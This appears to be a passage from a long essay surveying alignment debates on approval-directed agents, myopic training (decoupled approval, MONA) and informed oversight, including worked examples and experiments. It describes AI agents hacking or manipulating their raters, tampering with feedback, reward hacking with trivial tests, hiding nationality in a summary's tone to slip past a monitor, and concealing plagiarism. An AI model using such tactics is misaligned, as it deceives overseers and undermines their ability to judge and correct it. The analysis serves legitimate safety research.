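The commenter wasn't satisfied and gave a sharper example, an argument that would "mindhack" Hugh if he read it, so that he adopted an alien set of values and gave Arthur high approval. Wouldn't Arthur show it to him, the commenter asked, for essentially the same reason one-step AIXI would?

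Christiano answered with a choice between two actions. NULL does nothing, and HACK hacks Hugh. Four ratings matter, because Hugh may be hacked or unhacked when he rates each action. Christiano gave no figures, but these will serve as an illustration:

| Action | Unhacked Hugh's rating | Hacked Hugh's rating |
|---|---|---|
| NULL | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| HACK | 0.1 | 1.0 |

One-step AIXI hacks Hugh because it will get a rating of 1.0 from a hacked Hugh, compared with 0.8 from an unhacked Hugh if it does nothing.

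Arthur first estimates the probability p that it will hack Hugh. It then uses p to average over the two versions of Hugh, with the same weights for both actions:

NULL: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.8 − 0.7p

HACK: 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p = 0.1 + 0.9p

HACK scores higher if p is greater than 0.7/1.6, or 0.4375. Arthur therefore hacks Hugh only if it already thinks it is fairly likely to do so.

Arthur's expectation about whether it will hack can be self-fulfilling. If it is sure it won't hack, it expects a rating of 0.8 from NULL and 0.1 from HACK, so it does nothing. If it is sure it will, it expects 0.1 from NULL and 1.0 from HACK, so it hacks. Beliefs in between tend to move towards 0 or 1. At p = 0.3, NULL has an expected rating of 0.59 and HACK 0.37, so Arthur does nothing and has reason to lower its estimate. At p = 0.6, HACK is ahead, with 0.64 to NULL's 0.38. Christiano wrote that it was hard to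 know what would actually happen, and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to break the tie.

The formula in his comment appears to swap the two probabilities. It multiplies the unhacked Hugh's ratings by P(hack) and the hacked Hugh's by P(no hack). With the ratings above, Arthur would then hack only if it put P(hack) below 0.5625. This contradicts Christiano's conclusion that Arthur hacks if P(hack) is high enough, so the swap is almost certainly a mistake, and the calculation above corrects it.

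In general, let g be the amount by which an unhacked Hugh prefers NULL, and h the amount by which a hacked Hugh prefers HACK. If both are positive, Arthur hacks when p is greater than

g / (g + h)

The action that raises every rating by 0.2 is harmless because Hugh still prefers Y afterwards, so no belief can make Arthur choose X. The mindhacking argument, however, reverses Hugh's ranking, which makes it dangerous.

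### How far this answers the critic

Christiano did show that Arthur differs from one-step AIXI, which hacks whenever hacking gets the better rating. An agent that starts out knowing no mindhacking arguments would presumably also start with a p close to zero, and would have no reason to look for one. But this is a weaker claim than the one in his essay, because Arthur now leaves Hugh's judgement alone as long as it expects to, rather than by design.

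The threshold also falls quickly for milder forms of manipulation. An unhacked Hugh gives HACK only 0.1 in the table because it is an obvious outrage. If HACK instead looked like an ordinary, slightly one-sided memo, he might rate it 0.75. Then g is 0.05, h is still 0.9, and Arthur sends the memo if it thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that it will send it. If the unhacked Hugh slightly prefers the memo to silence, Arthur sends it regardless of what it expects to do. The protection is therefore weakest against manipulation that Hugh is least likely to notice.

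A lasting hack is worse, because if Hugh stays hacked after a single accident, every later rating comes from the hacked Hugh, who prefers HACK by 1.0 to 0.1. Arthur doesn't need to plan this, since it learns from the ratings it gets.

Christiano said he didn't consider the calculation a major part of the protection. He put more weight on keeping the set of actions small enough to make one-step attacks unlikely, and on defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action didn't happen. Under that definition only the unhacked column counts, so Arthur compares 0.8 with 0.1 and leaves Hugh alone, whatever it expects itself to do. Abram Demski later relied on the present human's judgement in a similar way.

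This works well against the network attack, because Hugh can read a description of an attack on his terminal without losing control of the terminal. It works much less well against an argument, because Hugh would have to read the argument to judge it, which is the problem Christiano conceded in 2015. The unhacked Hugh's considered rating of 0.1 is then unobtainable, and the only available rating of HACK is the hacked Hugh's 1.0. Arthur therefore compares 1.0 with 0.8, as AIXI does.

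Hugh could rate a summary instead, but then he depends on whoever writes the summary. He could also give a low rating to any message in which Arthur tries hard to persuade him, though he would then turn away good arguments too. Christiano's replies therefore don't rule out the commenter's example, at least if such arguments exist and Arthur can find one.

### What decoupled approval settled

The decoupled learner of Uesato and colleagues performs one action and learns from the rating of another. It handles Christiano's example of X and Y because X raises all of Hugh's ratings equally, but their proof does not cover the mindhacking argument.

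Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the rating specifically for queries about that same action, as HACK does. With the ratings above, their method gives Christiano's corrected formula. If the agent currently hacks with probability p, queries about NULL have an average rating of 0.8 − 0.7p and queries about HACK 0.1 + 0.9p, so training discourages hacking when p is below 0.4375 and encourages it when p is above. An ordinary one-step learner, rated on what it has just done, gets 1.0 for HACK and 0.8 for NULL, so training pushes it towards hacking from any starting point. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their method might still avoid tampering if the agent rarely chose self-aggrandizing actions, but left this for future work.

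Their experiment helps separate the effect of short-sightedness from the effect of decoupling. The agent moves around a simulated room and collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The agent learns from feedback in the form of a number, encoded by the distance between two blocks in the same room, and it can push or throw those blocks.

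| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner that plans for future reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| One-step learner, rated on the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| One-step learner, rated on an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learner whose feedback the blocks cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% probably consists of accidents, and the decoupled agent did no worse. Most of the improvement had already come from the change to one-step learning from approval. The one-step agent without decoupling behaved much as Christiano had predicted. It didn't go out of its way to tamper, but when it happened to come across a block while collecting apples, it threw the block to get a high score and then went back to collecting apples.

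Uesato and colleagues warned against generalizing from this because, in realistic uses, a single high-level action, such as an instruction to another program, might set off a long sequence of smaller ones and tamper with the feedback along the way. The commenter made a similar point about the network attack.

They also tried training the ordinary agent with a penalty whenever a detector caught it tampering. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off. Overall it tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than without the penalty.

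### Rating actions after seeing where they led

One-step training is demanding for the overseer. If Arthur sends an email on Hugh's behalf, Hugh can give an ordinary learner a rating of 0 at first and a reward later, when the reply shows whether the email was a good idea. A one-step learner never connects that later reward with the email, so Hugh has to judge the email when Arthur sends it. An obvious way around this is for Hugh to wait until Arthur has finished the whole series of actions, look at the results, and then rate each action separately.

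Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the work on decoupled approval, questioned the value of one-step training in a 2020 essay, and the discussion of it turned to this suggestion. The objection was that rating the whole series afterwards restores the incentive to manipulate over many steps. Suppose Arthur sends Hugh four reports on a leaking roof, each slightly more reassuring than the evidence warrants, and by the end Hugh believes the roof is sound. If Hugh then looks back and rates the reports, he will give all four high marks for leading to what he thinks is a good result. Training then reinforces every step of the deception because Hugh's ratings take the final result into account, even though Arthur never looked further ahead than the next rating.

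A defender of one-step training suggested ending the series before it was long enough for this to happen. But Hugh must still estimate where each action will lead, and the critic thought that competitive agents would need overseers who mostly judged actions by their consequences. The defender hoped that AI assistants could help the overseer stay more capable than the agent, which would give the overseer other ways to recognize a good step. They also agreed that training an agent on its next rating doesn't guarantee that it will think only one step ahead.

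### MONA

The most direct test of these ideas came from researchers at Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined one-step training with ratings that look ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to maximize the sum of its present and future rewards. A MONA agent in situation s learns to take the action a that maximizes

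r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn to pursue long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step makes sense. Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's 2014 essay as having a similar aim.

They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same ratings for both methods. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another language model rated the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then a program that returned its input unchanged. It scored well on its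 own tests but badly on a separate set it never saw. The MONA agent had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

In the second setting, the model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalizes any reference to nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that income and expenses predict the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by learning to describe the same finances in a gloomier tone if the applicant was English, which the monitor almost never penalized. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. The MONA agent scored about 0.4,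 and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

The third setting is a small grid in which an agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees the first box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and pushes in both. The one-step agent didn't do this. In another trial, the researchers started with an agent that always cheated, and MONA training stopped the cheating.

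That last result doesn't test the worry about Arthur's self-fulfilling hack, because the approval came from a fixed calculation that the agent couldn't corrupt. An agent that cheated still got uncorrupted ratings, whereas in the NULL and HACK example, a hacking agent gets its ratings from a hacked Hugh.

The programming result also depends on the rater. In his interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan pointed out that if the rater cared only about correctness, ten trivial tests would score as well as ten thorough ones, and one-step training would not discourage the trivial ones. Lindner said the rater probably also had a slight preference for fuller tests, much as a person would find ten copies of the same test odd, and he considered this realistic. MONA therefore needs an overseer who at least mildly prefers honest work to the preparations for cheating.

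### When outcomes leak into the approval

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on results. In the loan setting, they gave each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used its score as the approval for the summary. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but it went back to hiding the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. This supports the 2020 objection that a one-step agent can learn a manipulation that takes several steps to work if the rating of a step depends on later results.

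They concluded that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer in advance, without using its actual consequences. The drawback is that the agent can't learn even an excellent strategy if the overseer doesn't foresee its value.

But the overseer's approval can also depend on consequences he imagines. Filan gave Lindner an example from Ngo in which an AI is writing a book. After the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the finished book, which is in fact propaganda for AI. He likes it, either because the propaganda fools him or because he expects the book to sell, so he approves of the paragraph. Lindner accepted that an agent with such a plan could score best even under one-step training. He thought training was unlikely to produce such an agent, because the early moves towards the plan would have to earn approval before the agent had any plan to follow.

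Filan then suggested how this might happen gradually. An AI that designs chemicals happens to find one that makes its overseer slightly woozy and contented. The overseer foresees that he will feel good and approve of it, takes this as a sign of progress, and approves now. The next chemical is a little stronger. Lindner couldn't explain why this was impossible, and said the question was how likely such cases were. The problem arises only if the overseer foresees the good result but not what is wrong with it, because an overseer who doesn't foresee the result won't reward the plan, and one who also sees how it comes about will reject it. Lindner thought this combination was rare in one person, though he accepted that it could occur if a prediction market supplied the approval.

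### Manipulation within a single step

None of this protects Hugh from an argument that works in one message. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent reward hacking within a single step. Their example is a chatbot that tells users what they already believe because users rate such answers highly. They proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations and ratings, but does have an incentive to control its current approval. They write that it could do this by making a human rater think that an action will lead to good results. They add that letting the agent explain its action before the rating can make single-step hacking more likely. But an overseer who knows less than the agent will often need the explanation.

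Farquhar and colleagues still favor MONA for a practical reason. A single step gives the agent fewer ways to cheat than a long series does, so the remaining cheating should be easier for people to spot and prevent. They advise designers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm. Christiano had made a similar recommendation about small actions in 2014. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a severe restriction for a strongly superhuman agent, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

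The commenter who asked about hypnosis in 2014 expected Arthur to choose whatever stimulus made a simulated Hugh most approving, because the design rewards a high rating regardless of how Arthur gets it. The commenter who compared Arthur to AIXI expected it to seize the rating terminal or show Hugh a mindhacking argument, because even an agent that looks only one step ahead gains from an action that improves its next rating. Neither said how capable Arthur would have to be or when this might happen. Mindhacking would require an agent that can find a serious flaw in human psychology and exploit it in a single action, and the second commenter left open whether such a flaw exists.

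## Yudkowsky, 2015–2018, on why maximizing over the user's answer optimizes the user

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the problem began with the instruction to maximize, before any particular trick such as hypnosis, a captured terminal or a mindhacking argument, each of which a designer could hope to block separately. In *User maximization*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that if designers tell an AI to choose whatever maximizes some quantity X, and X includes an interaction with the user, "you've just told the AI to optimize the user." His user, whom he sometimes calls the operator or the programmer, has the same role as Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's scheme.

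### The user inside the formula

Yudkowsky's example is an AI that picks the policy most likely to fulfill the user's instructions. What the user asks for depends partly on what the AI has said and done beforehand. If the instructions are a variable inside the formula, the AI can raise its score by getting the user to give easier ones.

Suppose Hugh plans to ask the AI to rewire his whole house, which it would manage with probability 0.3. He might settle for a new light switch, which it would manage with probability 0.99. If the AI waits for instructions, it scores 0.3. If it first gives Hugh a gloomy account of what rewiring involves, and this has an even chance of making him settle for the switch, it scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.645.

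The designers could fix the instruction as a constant, so that only a rewired house counts. The assistant would then gain nothing from the gloomy speech, but it would also gain nothing from listening to Hugh when he has a good reason to change his mind, such as the house being about to be demolished. A useful assistant has to follow new instructions without preferring some over others, which is roughly what Armstrong wanted from his indifferent agent.

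In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky applies the idea to any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that must deal with people to get what it wants. By default, it has an instrumental incentive to optimize those people, because influencing them helps it reach its goal. For instance, an AGI that wants to improve itself also wants its programmers not to interfere.

For an approval-maximizing agent, the argument comes down to three premises:

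1. The agent produces the output a with the highest score S(a).
2. S(a) depends on h(a), the answer a human gives after seeing a.
3. An output can produce a favourable answer by being good, or by working on the human's mistakes, fears or vanity, and S(a) registers only the answer.

The agent therefore searches through ways of producing the answer and will use whichever works best. Arthur, Christiano's approval-directed agent, is scored on Hugh's answer itself, whereas in the rewiring example the answer is a means to a high score. Counterfactual ratings don't remove the problem, because Hugh, real or imagined, still has to look at an action to rate it.

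*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Yudkowsky's argument establishes only the first, an incentive to influence the user. Such influence need not be manipulative, since a good teacher also chooses words for their effect on a student. The argument's premises are hard to dispute for an agent that actually maximizes, so the disagreement is mostly about how much harm follows and whether anything can contain it.

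An obvious fix would be to penalize manipulation, which would require a definition of manipulation that the AI could apply. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews many attempts to define manipulation and related ideas precisely, and argues that none helps much with getting future AGIs to talk to people without trying to manipulate their desires.

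### Choosing among a thousand explanations

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* includes a problem of this kind in its list of things nobody knows how to do. An AI must explain things to its programmers without putting them "inside an argmax" for how well it explains. An argmax picks whichever option scores highest.

Suppose an AI wants to change the control software of a power station and has to explain the plan to Hugh. It drafts 1,000 explanations, predicts how satisfied he would be with each, and sends him the one with the highest prediction. His satisfaction is the sum of how well the explanation informs him and how reassuring he finds it regardless of what it tells him. Assume these two quantities vary independently among the drafts, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

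The best of 1,000 drafts will then beat the average by about 4.6 points of satisfaction, half from better information and half from extra reassurance. With only three drafts, the winner gains about 0.6 from each. The wider search gives Hugh a better explanation, but also a more soothing one, which nobody requested. If reassurance varied s times as much as information, it would account for s²/(1 + s²) of the gain, or 90% when s is 3.

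Under these assumptions, Hugh is still better informed than an average draft would leave him. The result is worse if a few possible explanations, like Armstrong's siren worlds, score extremely high by exploiting a weakness in the judge.

The source of the drafts also matters. In *Act-based agents*, Christiano wrote that a massive crater of "good enough" behaviors surrounds the right one, so designers only need to land somewhere inside it. In a comment beneath the essay on Arbital, Ryan Carey agreed, provided that the AI draws its actions from the range of things humans do. He wrote that an AI that optimizes instead could still run into options its designers never foresaw, with catastrophic results.

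A calculation supports him. Suppose a human writer would produce a mind-bending explanation of the power station once in ten million attempts. If the AI picks the best of 1,000 drafts written as a human would write them, the chance that it sends Hugh a mind-bending one is at most 1,000 in ten million, or 1 in 10,000, however much he would love it. This limit rises with the number of drafts, and at ten million it no longer rules anything out. It doesn't apply at all to an AI that composes its explanation to suit a detailed model of Hugh, even if the AI shows him only one draft.

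### Which agents Yudkowsky had in mind

Yudkowsky wrote about AGI, often about what he called a Task AGI, which carries out a series of limited orders from people. He thought such a system might be easier to make safe than one that pursues long-term goals on its own, partly because it can consult its users before and during a task. But each consultation also gives the AI a chance to influence them.

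Yudkowsky didn't say how intelligent a machine must be before the problem begins. Arbital uses his term "advanced agent" for a machine with cognitive abilities that make its alignment worth worrying about. The ability that matters most here is predicting how people will respond. Arbital's page on Task AGI includes a design called the "behaviorist genie", which would be allowed to understand the material world extremely well but not to model human minds in much detail. Such a machine would find it hard to choose an explanation based on the effect it would have on Hugh. Arthur can't be limited in the same way, because he decides what to do by predicting how Hugh will respond.

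An agent that receives ratings as reward may need less ability than this, because it can learn through training what raises the score without having an explicit theory of its rater. The loan agent that Farquhar and colleagues trained, for example, learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It was an ordinary language model, far from AGI, though the monitor it evaded was a program, not a person.

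Yudkowsky doubted that experiments on weak systems would settle much. In a discussion on Arbital, Christiano proposed treating most of these problems as learning problems. For example, people would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid them. How hard each problem was would then be an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that they couldn't test their difference of opinion "before the mission-critical stage". Christiano could expect better prediction to fix any bad behavior in simple systems, and Yudkowsky could say of perfect behavior that the tests had been too similar to the training problems. He may be right, but his argument also means that good behavior from today's chatbots would be only weak evidence against his prediction.

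### The exchange of December 2015

In the comments on Task AGI, Christiano tried to show that a safe AI which consults people could become one that mostly predicts them. He started with a "genie" that behaves safely as long as humans are involved. His "pseudo-genie" would consult a human only occasionally. Otherwise, it would predict the human's response and act as though it had received it. Christiano thought constant consultation would quickly become impractical, especially if people needed help from other AIs that also had to consult people.

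Christiano's weak claim was that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed too. His strong claim was that, if the human behaved sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. He didn't expect such errors, for the same reason he thought even a vague model of people would keep an agent from killing them.

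Yudkowsky had already described a failure that can occur even when the AI's predictions are accurate. He imagined Christiano writing down an approval-directed design, and himself asking whether the AI would seek out a proposal that kills you but to which "it would correctly predict that you'd say 'yes'". Optimization would have found something extreme that you approve by mistake. He expected Christiano to add a safeguard and the exchange to repeat. In the power-station example, Hugh approves the plan because he doesn't realize that it disables an alarm, and the AI correctly predicts his approval.

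Elsewhere Christiano answered another objection he attributed to Yudkowsky, that an AI might conclude that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, get the details of their values slightly wrong, and kill its users as a result. Christiano replied that any human would find this a comically bad prediction. That is a fair reply to worries about misprediction, but it doesn't address the case of Hugh and the alarm.

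Christiano came closest to addressing the real disagreement in a parenthetical remark. He thought that a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) could learn to identify most of the instructions to which a human would vigorously object. He added that something might indeed go wrong if plans were optimized to get past this classifier, but that such optimization "seems like it should never ever happen". This is reasonable for the pseudo-genie, which guesses what Hugh would say and doesn't search for instructions that get past a classifier. But an agent that compares a huge number of plans and picks the one with the highest predicted rating comes much closer to what he ruled out. Christiano acknowledged in the same thread that approval might raise additional concerns compared with imitation, but he set them aside as a separate matter. His argument is therefore stronger support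 for predicting the overseer's instructions than for maximizing the overseer's approval.

Yudkowsky (2015) replied on 31 December that the weak claim seemed true "so long as nothing goes wrong". The human might answer differently after 99 simulated questions than after 99 real ones. The pseudo-genie's messages to the human might also differ from the original genie's, which could introduce new cases of "operator maximization". This appears to be the problem he named user maximization three months later.

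He objected to the strong claim because a prediction can be reasonable given the evidence and still seem absurd to the person it concerns. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which is full of white balls, and the human thinks the AI is a fool. The barrels stand for parts of human judgement that the AI can't infer from the rest.

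Small errors might also add up. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each round of instructions that Hugh would say something vital. Over 100 rounds, an AI that always assumes his most likely response will assume he stays silent throughout, but the real Hugh has about a 63% chance of speaking up at least once. The AI could avoid this error, for instance by drawing its predictions at random in proportion to their probability. The barrel problem is harder to fix, because studying the existing examples more carefully doesn't reveal what is in the tenth barrel.

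Errors like these are more dangerous in an agent that maximizes than in the pseudo-genie, which encounters them by accident. An agent that searches for the highest predicted rating will tend to choose plans that the predicted Hugh rates higher than the real Hugh would.

### Christiano's defence of maximization

Christiano acknowledged the concern in his Arbital essay *In defense of maximization*. The best-rated action might be one that the overseer misunderstands in a way that makes its consequences look impossibly good, and the best-rated argument might be the one that best exploits human fallibility. He wrote that it would be unfortunate to build a system that actively seeks out such failures, and added, "But that's exactly what an approval-maximizer does!"

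As in his concrete proposal, the overseer reviews only a small fraction of actions. This limits how often anyone reads something designed to mislead, but it doesn't change what the AI chooses. If Hugh reviews one action in 100 and the AI can't tell which, the chance of review multiplies every action's expected approval by 0.01, which doesn't change their ranking. The AI will therefore still choose the action that would look best to Hugh in the 99 cases he doesn't review.

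Christiano gave four reasons for being less worried. One was that the overseer rates actions rather than outcomes, so the main remaining problems are deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer. He thought these were much easier to address than everything that can go wrong when an AI searches through possible futures. He may be right, but they are the same failures that Yudkowsky's argument predicts.

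His most important safeguard is to give the overseer AI assistants about as powerful as the agent. These assistants could point out misunderstandings, raise the best objections to a proposal or correct the overseer's reasoning. The overseer could also moderate a debate between two agents with rival proposals. In the power-station case, a rival agent would have a good reason to tell Hugh about the alarm.

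This changes the situation considerably, because Hugh no longer faces a skilled persuader alone. But the rival also gets its reward from Hugh's verdict, so two agents are now optimizing for his verdict instead of one. The arrangement works if exposing a trick is usually easier than making it succeed, but it fails if the agent first persuades Hugh that critics can't be trusted, or if both proposals look better when he doesn't know about the alarm. Much of Christiano's case depends on honest objections generally winning, but he gave no argument that they do.

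He also suggested having slightly weaker AI systems look for flaws in the rating process before the overseer sees a proposal. This is meant to address attacks that would do irreversible damage at once, before an assistant could object. His remaining reason was the idea of approval-directed internal steps from his 2014 essay. He now added that the lowest level could consist of routines weaker than the overseer and so less able to exploit him.

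He concluded that he had no "credible concrete scenario" in which maximization was especially problematic, and that the safeguards were plausibly sufficient. Still, he would feel more comfortable with systems that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit their users. But if the agent is better than its designers at finding failures, their inability to describe one is only weak evidence of safety.

### Whether goal-directed agents have the same problem

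In his 2015 essay *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano compared his design with a goal-directed one. His design still requires someone to define what it means for the overseer to approve of an action on reflection, and to build a system that finds highly rated actions. According to the text on Arbital, he wrote that in both cases "there would be a precisely analogous problem" for anyone building a goal-directed agent.

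Christiano presented this as part of the case against him, though it reads like a defence. The sceptic objects that approval-direction hides the hard problems inside the agent or the definition of approval without solving them. Christiano answered that these problems didn't seem to him much like those of rational agency, and that he would do very different research on them. He listed the danger of distorted judgement separately, as a concern about training on human supervision. In his conclusion, though, he wrote that both approaches would need the work his critics were asking for.

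Comparing approval-maximizing agents with goal-directed ones is useful to someone who has to build one or the other. Yudkowsky's examples are mostly goal-directed agents, so he would presumably agree that switching to a goal-directed design wouldn't avoid the problem. But the fact that goal-directed agents share the problem doesn't make approval-maximizing agents safe.

It also leaves out designs that are neither, such as an AI that settles for a good enough explanation, avoids modelling the user, or imitates what a person would have written. None of these picks the output that gets the best response from Hugh, though each gives up some usefulness or raises its own difficulties. Yudkowsky considered imitation the most interesting of Christiano's ideas, and returned to it in 2018.

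### The 2018 critique of amplification

By then Christiano's main proposal was a training scheme called iterated distillation and amplification. As *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* summarizes it, the scheme starts with a human H and a simple agent A[0]. In the amplification step, H works with many copies of A[0], and together they can do more than H alone. The distillation step trains a new agent to do what this team does, but faster:

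A[n + 1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Copies of the new agent then assist H in the next round. Christiano hoped each agent would be more capable than the last and remain aligned with H.

Yudkowsky wrote down his doubts in March 2018, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published them with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the scheme he was criticizing.

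He pictured the team as a vast number of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day and passing messages to the others. No member would understand the whole. The team could end up running a search that maximized its own members' approval. If something much smarter than these people were trained to get large approval numbers out of them, he expected it to "hack" them, because they "are not secure systems".

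Christiano agreed that a team of aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization. He said amplification works only if it can improve the team's abilities without introducing such optimization. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can break difficult thinking into small pieces, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and run experiments on them.

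Yudkowsky saw one promising way to avoid the problem, which was to have the AI imitate a human exactly. Such an AI would have exactly the human's alignment, unlike an AI that learns to maximize an approval signal from that human. In the terms he used in 2016, the human's behavior becomes a constant that the AI has to match. For it to stay constant, he wrote, an untrusted superintelligence must learn only from fixed examples and must not choose its own questions. If it could choose them, it could again influence the people it was learning from.

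He used a problem he called "X-and-only-X" to illustrate what imitation would avoid. Suppose the designers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that it does and reward the AI accordingly, but they can't easily check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Relying on a user's approval poses the same difficulty, because it is easy to see that Hugh is satisfied with an explanation but hard to see that the explanation did nothing but inform him.

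How much protection an imperfect imitation of a person offers depends on how it differs from that person. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was known to differ only in being five IQ points dumber. He thought the protection would be gone if people knew only that a human judge couldn't tell the copy from a person, because the copy could do anything harmful that a human can't detect. Training an AI to pass such a test would also make it maximize a human's verdict.

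Yudkowsky also thought that imitating people exactly would be harder than surpassing them, much as it is harder to play Go indistinguishably from a particular master than to beat him. He thought an AI capable of such imitation would already be dangerously powerful. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation and said he had never planned to. He relied on informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer with insight into the agent's thinking would detect actions optimized for a harmful side effect. Other techniques would identify situations where the agent was especially likely to behave badly, or show that it wouldn't behave badly. If Yudkowsky could convince him that either part was impossible, Christiano wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

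Christiano again pointed out that other approaches to alignment faced most of the same difficulties. The comparison is more relevant here because he was arguing about which research to do. He preferred to work on the difficulties directly, and thought that the more abstract work on agents that MIRI favoured mostly postponed them.

Companies now combine the two methods that Yudkowsky contrasted. They first train a chatbot's underlying model to continue text written by people, which is an inexact form of imitation, and then tune it to give answers that people rate highly. By his argument, the incentive to manipulate the user comes from the tuning.

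Between 2015 and 2018, Yudkowsky expected maximizing agents to steer their users by getting them to give easier instructions, winning approval for plans whose dangers the users had missed, or hacking their judgement. They would do this because, when an agent's score depends on a human response, its search for the highest score covers every way of producing that response. He had AGI in mind, and in 2018 an agent much smarter than the people it learns to please, but he gave no capability threshold or date. He also didn't say which kind of steering would appear first or whether weaker systems would steer their users at all.

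## Informed oversight, 2015–2016, and the agent that knows more than its rater

An agent can also win approval it doesn't deserve without manipulating its overseer, if it knows something about its own work that the overseer doesn't. Yudkowsky's argument concerned an AI that influences the user through what it says, but this agent only has to withhold what it knows. Christiano and researchers at MIRI worked on this objection together in 2015 and 2016 under the name "informed oversight", the problem of giving the overseer enough of the agent's knowledge to judge its actions correctly.

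In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues included informed oversight among eight research topics for MIRI in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They observed that approval-direction assumes that a smarter agent, such as a human with time to think, can adequately oversee a simpler one. Programmers had already trained simple learners to pursue a person's short-term approval, but Taylor and colleagues argued that the assumption fails in general, even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

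### The plagiarized novel

Their example is a machine-learning system that was trained on many human novels and must write original ones. By many measures it is less intelligent than the person who judges its work, but it could reword an existing novel by some simple scheme. A text search would probably miss the copying, although anyone who compared the two books side by side would see it.

Suppose Arthur, the agent, has a library of a million novels and cheats by copying his story from one of them. Without a clue, Hugh would have to compare the story with half a million novels, on average, before finding the source. If someone told him the title, he could check it in an afternoon. Arthur's only advantage is knowing which novel he copied, and about 20 bits of information are enough to identify it.

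Now suppose that the best original story Arthur can write deserves a rating of 0.6. A reworded classic gets 0.9 if Hugh believes it is original and 0 if he finds out. If Hugh catches copying with probability q, a copied story has an expected rating of

0.9(1 − q)

which is more than 0.6 whenever q is below one third. Hugh may be an excellent judge of prose, and the story may really be as well written as he thinks. Arthur doesn't need to flatter, frighten or persuade him. He exploits a rating error that exists because Hugh can't see where the story came from.

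### Why a smarter overseer can miss it

Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a more formal account. An agent produces an output y with a true value U(y), and a smarter overseer gives it a reward B(y). The agent will do its honest best if B(y) is an "efficient estimate" of U(y) relative to the agent. Roughly, this means that

E[B(y)] = E[U(y)]

for every output y, where the agent works out both expectations from everything it knows. The overseer can make mistakes, as long as the agent can't tell in advance which way they will go. If Hugh's ratings are wrong by 0.2 in a random direction, Arthur can't profit from that. If Hugh overrates every copied story, and Arthur knows which stories he copied, he can.

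General intelligence doesn't guarantee this condition, because the agent may think of something while choosing y that never occurs to the overseer. In one of Arbital's examples, the agent has to fill in part of a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, and its entries are good if they belong to at least one of them. The agent finds a full solution and submits part of it. The overseer is better at Sudoku and finds several solutions, but most of them don't match the agent's entries, so he can't tell whether the entries are good.

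Another example uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose Hugh wants numbers that come from applying such a function to a string beginning with 111. Arthur picks a string and does the calculation. Hugh sees only the resulting number and would have to reverse the function to check whether the string began with 111.

A commenter on Arbital pointed out that both cases are easy to solve. Arthur can show Hugh the rest of the Sudoku grid or the original string, and will do so willingly because it raises his rating. The problem is harder when a short proof exists only for bad work. If Hugh wants numbers that did *not* come from such a string, Arthur can prove that he cheated but has no short way to prove that he didn't. Plagiarism is similar, since the title of one book proves that a story is copied but nothing that brief proves that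 it is original. The commenter expected realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, and thought the main question was how to get the agent to reveal the arguments against its own work.

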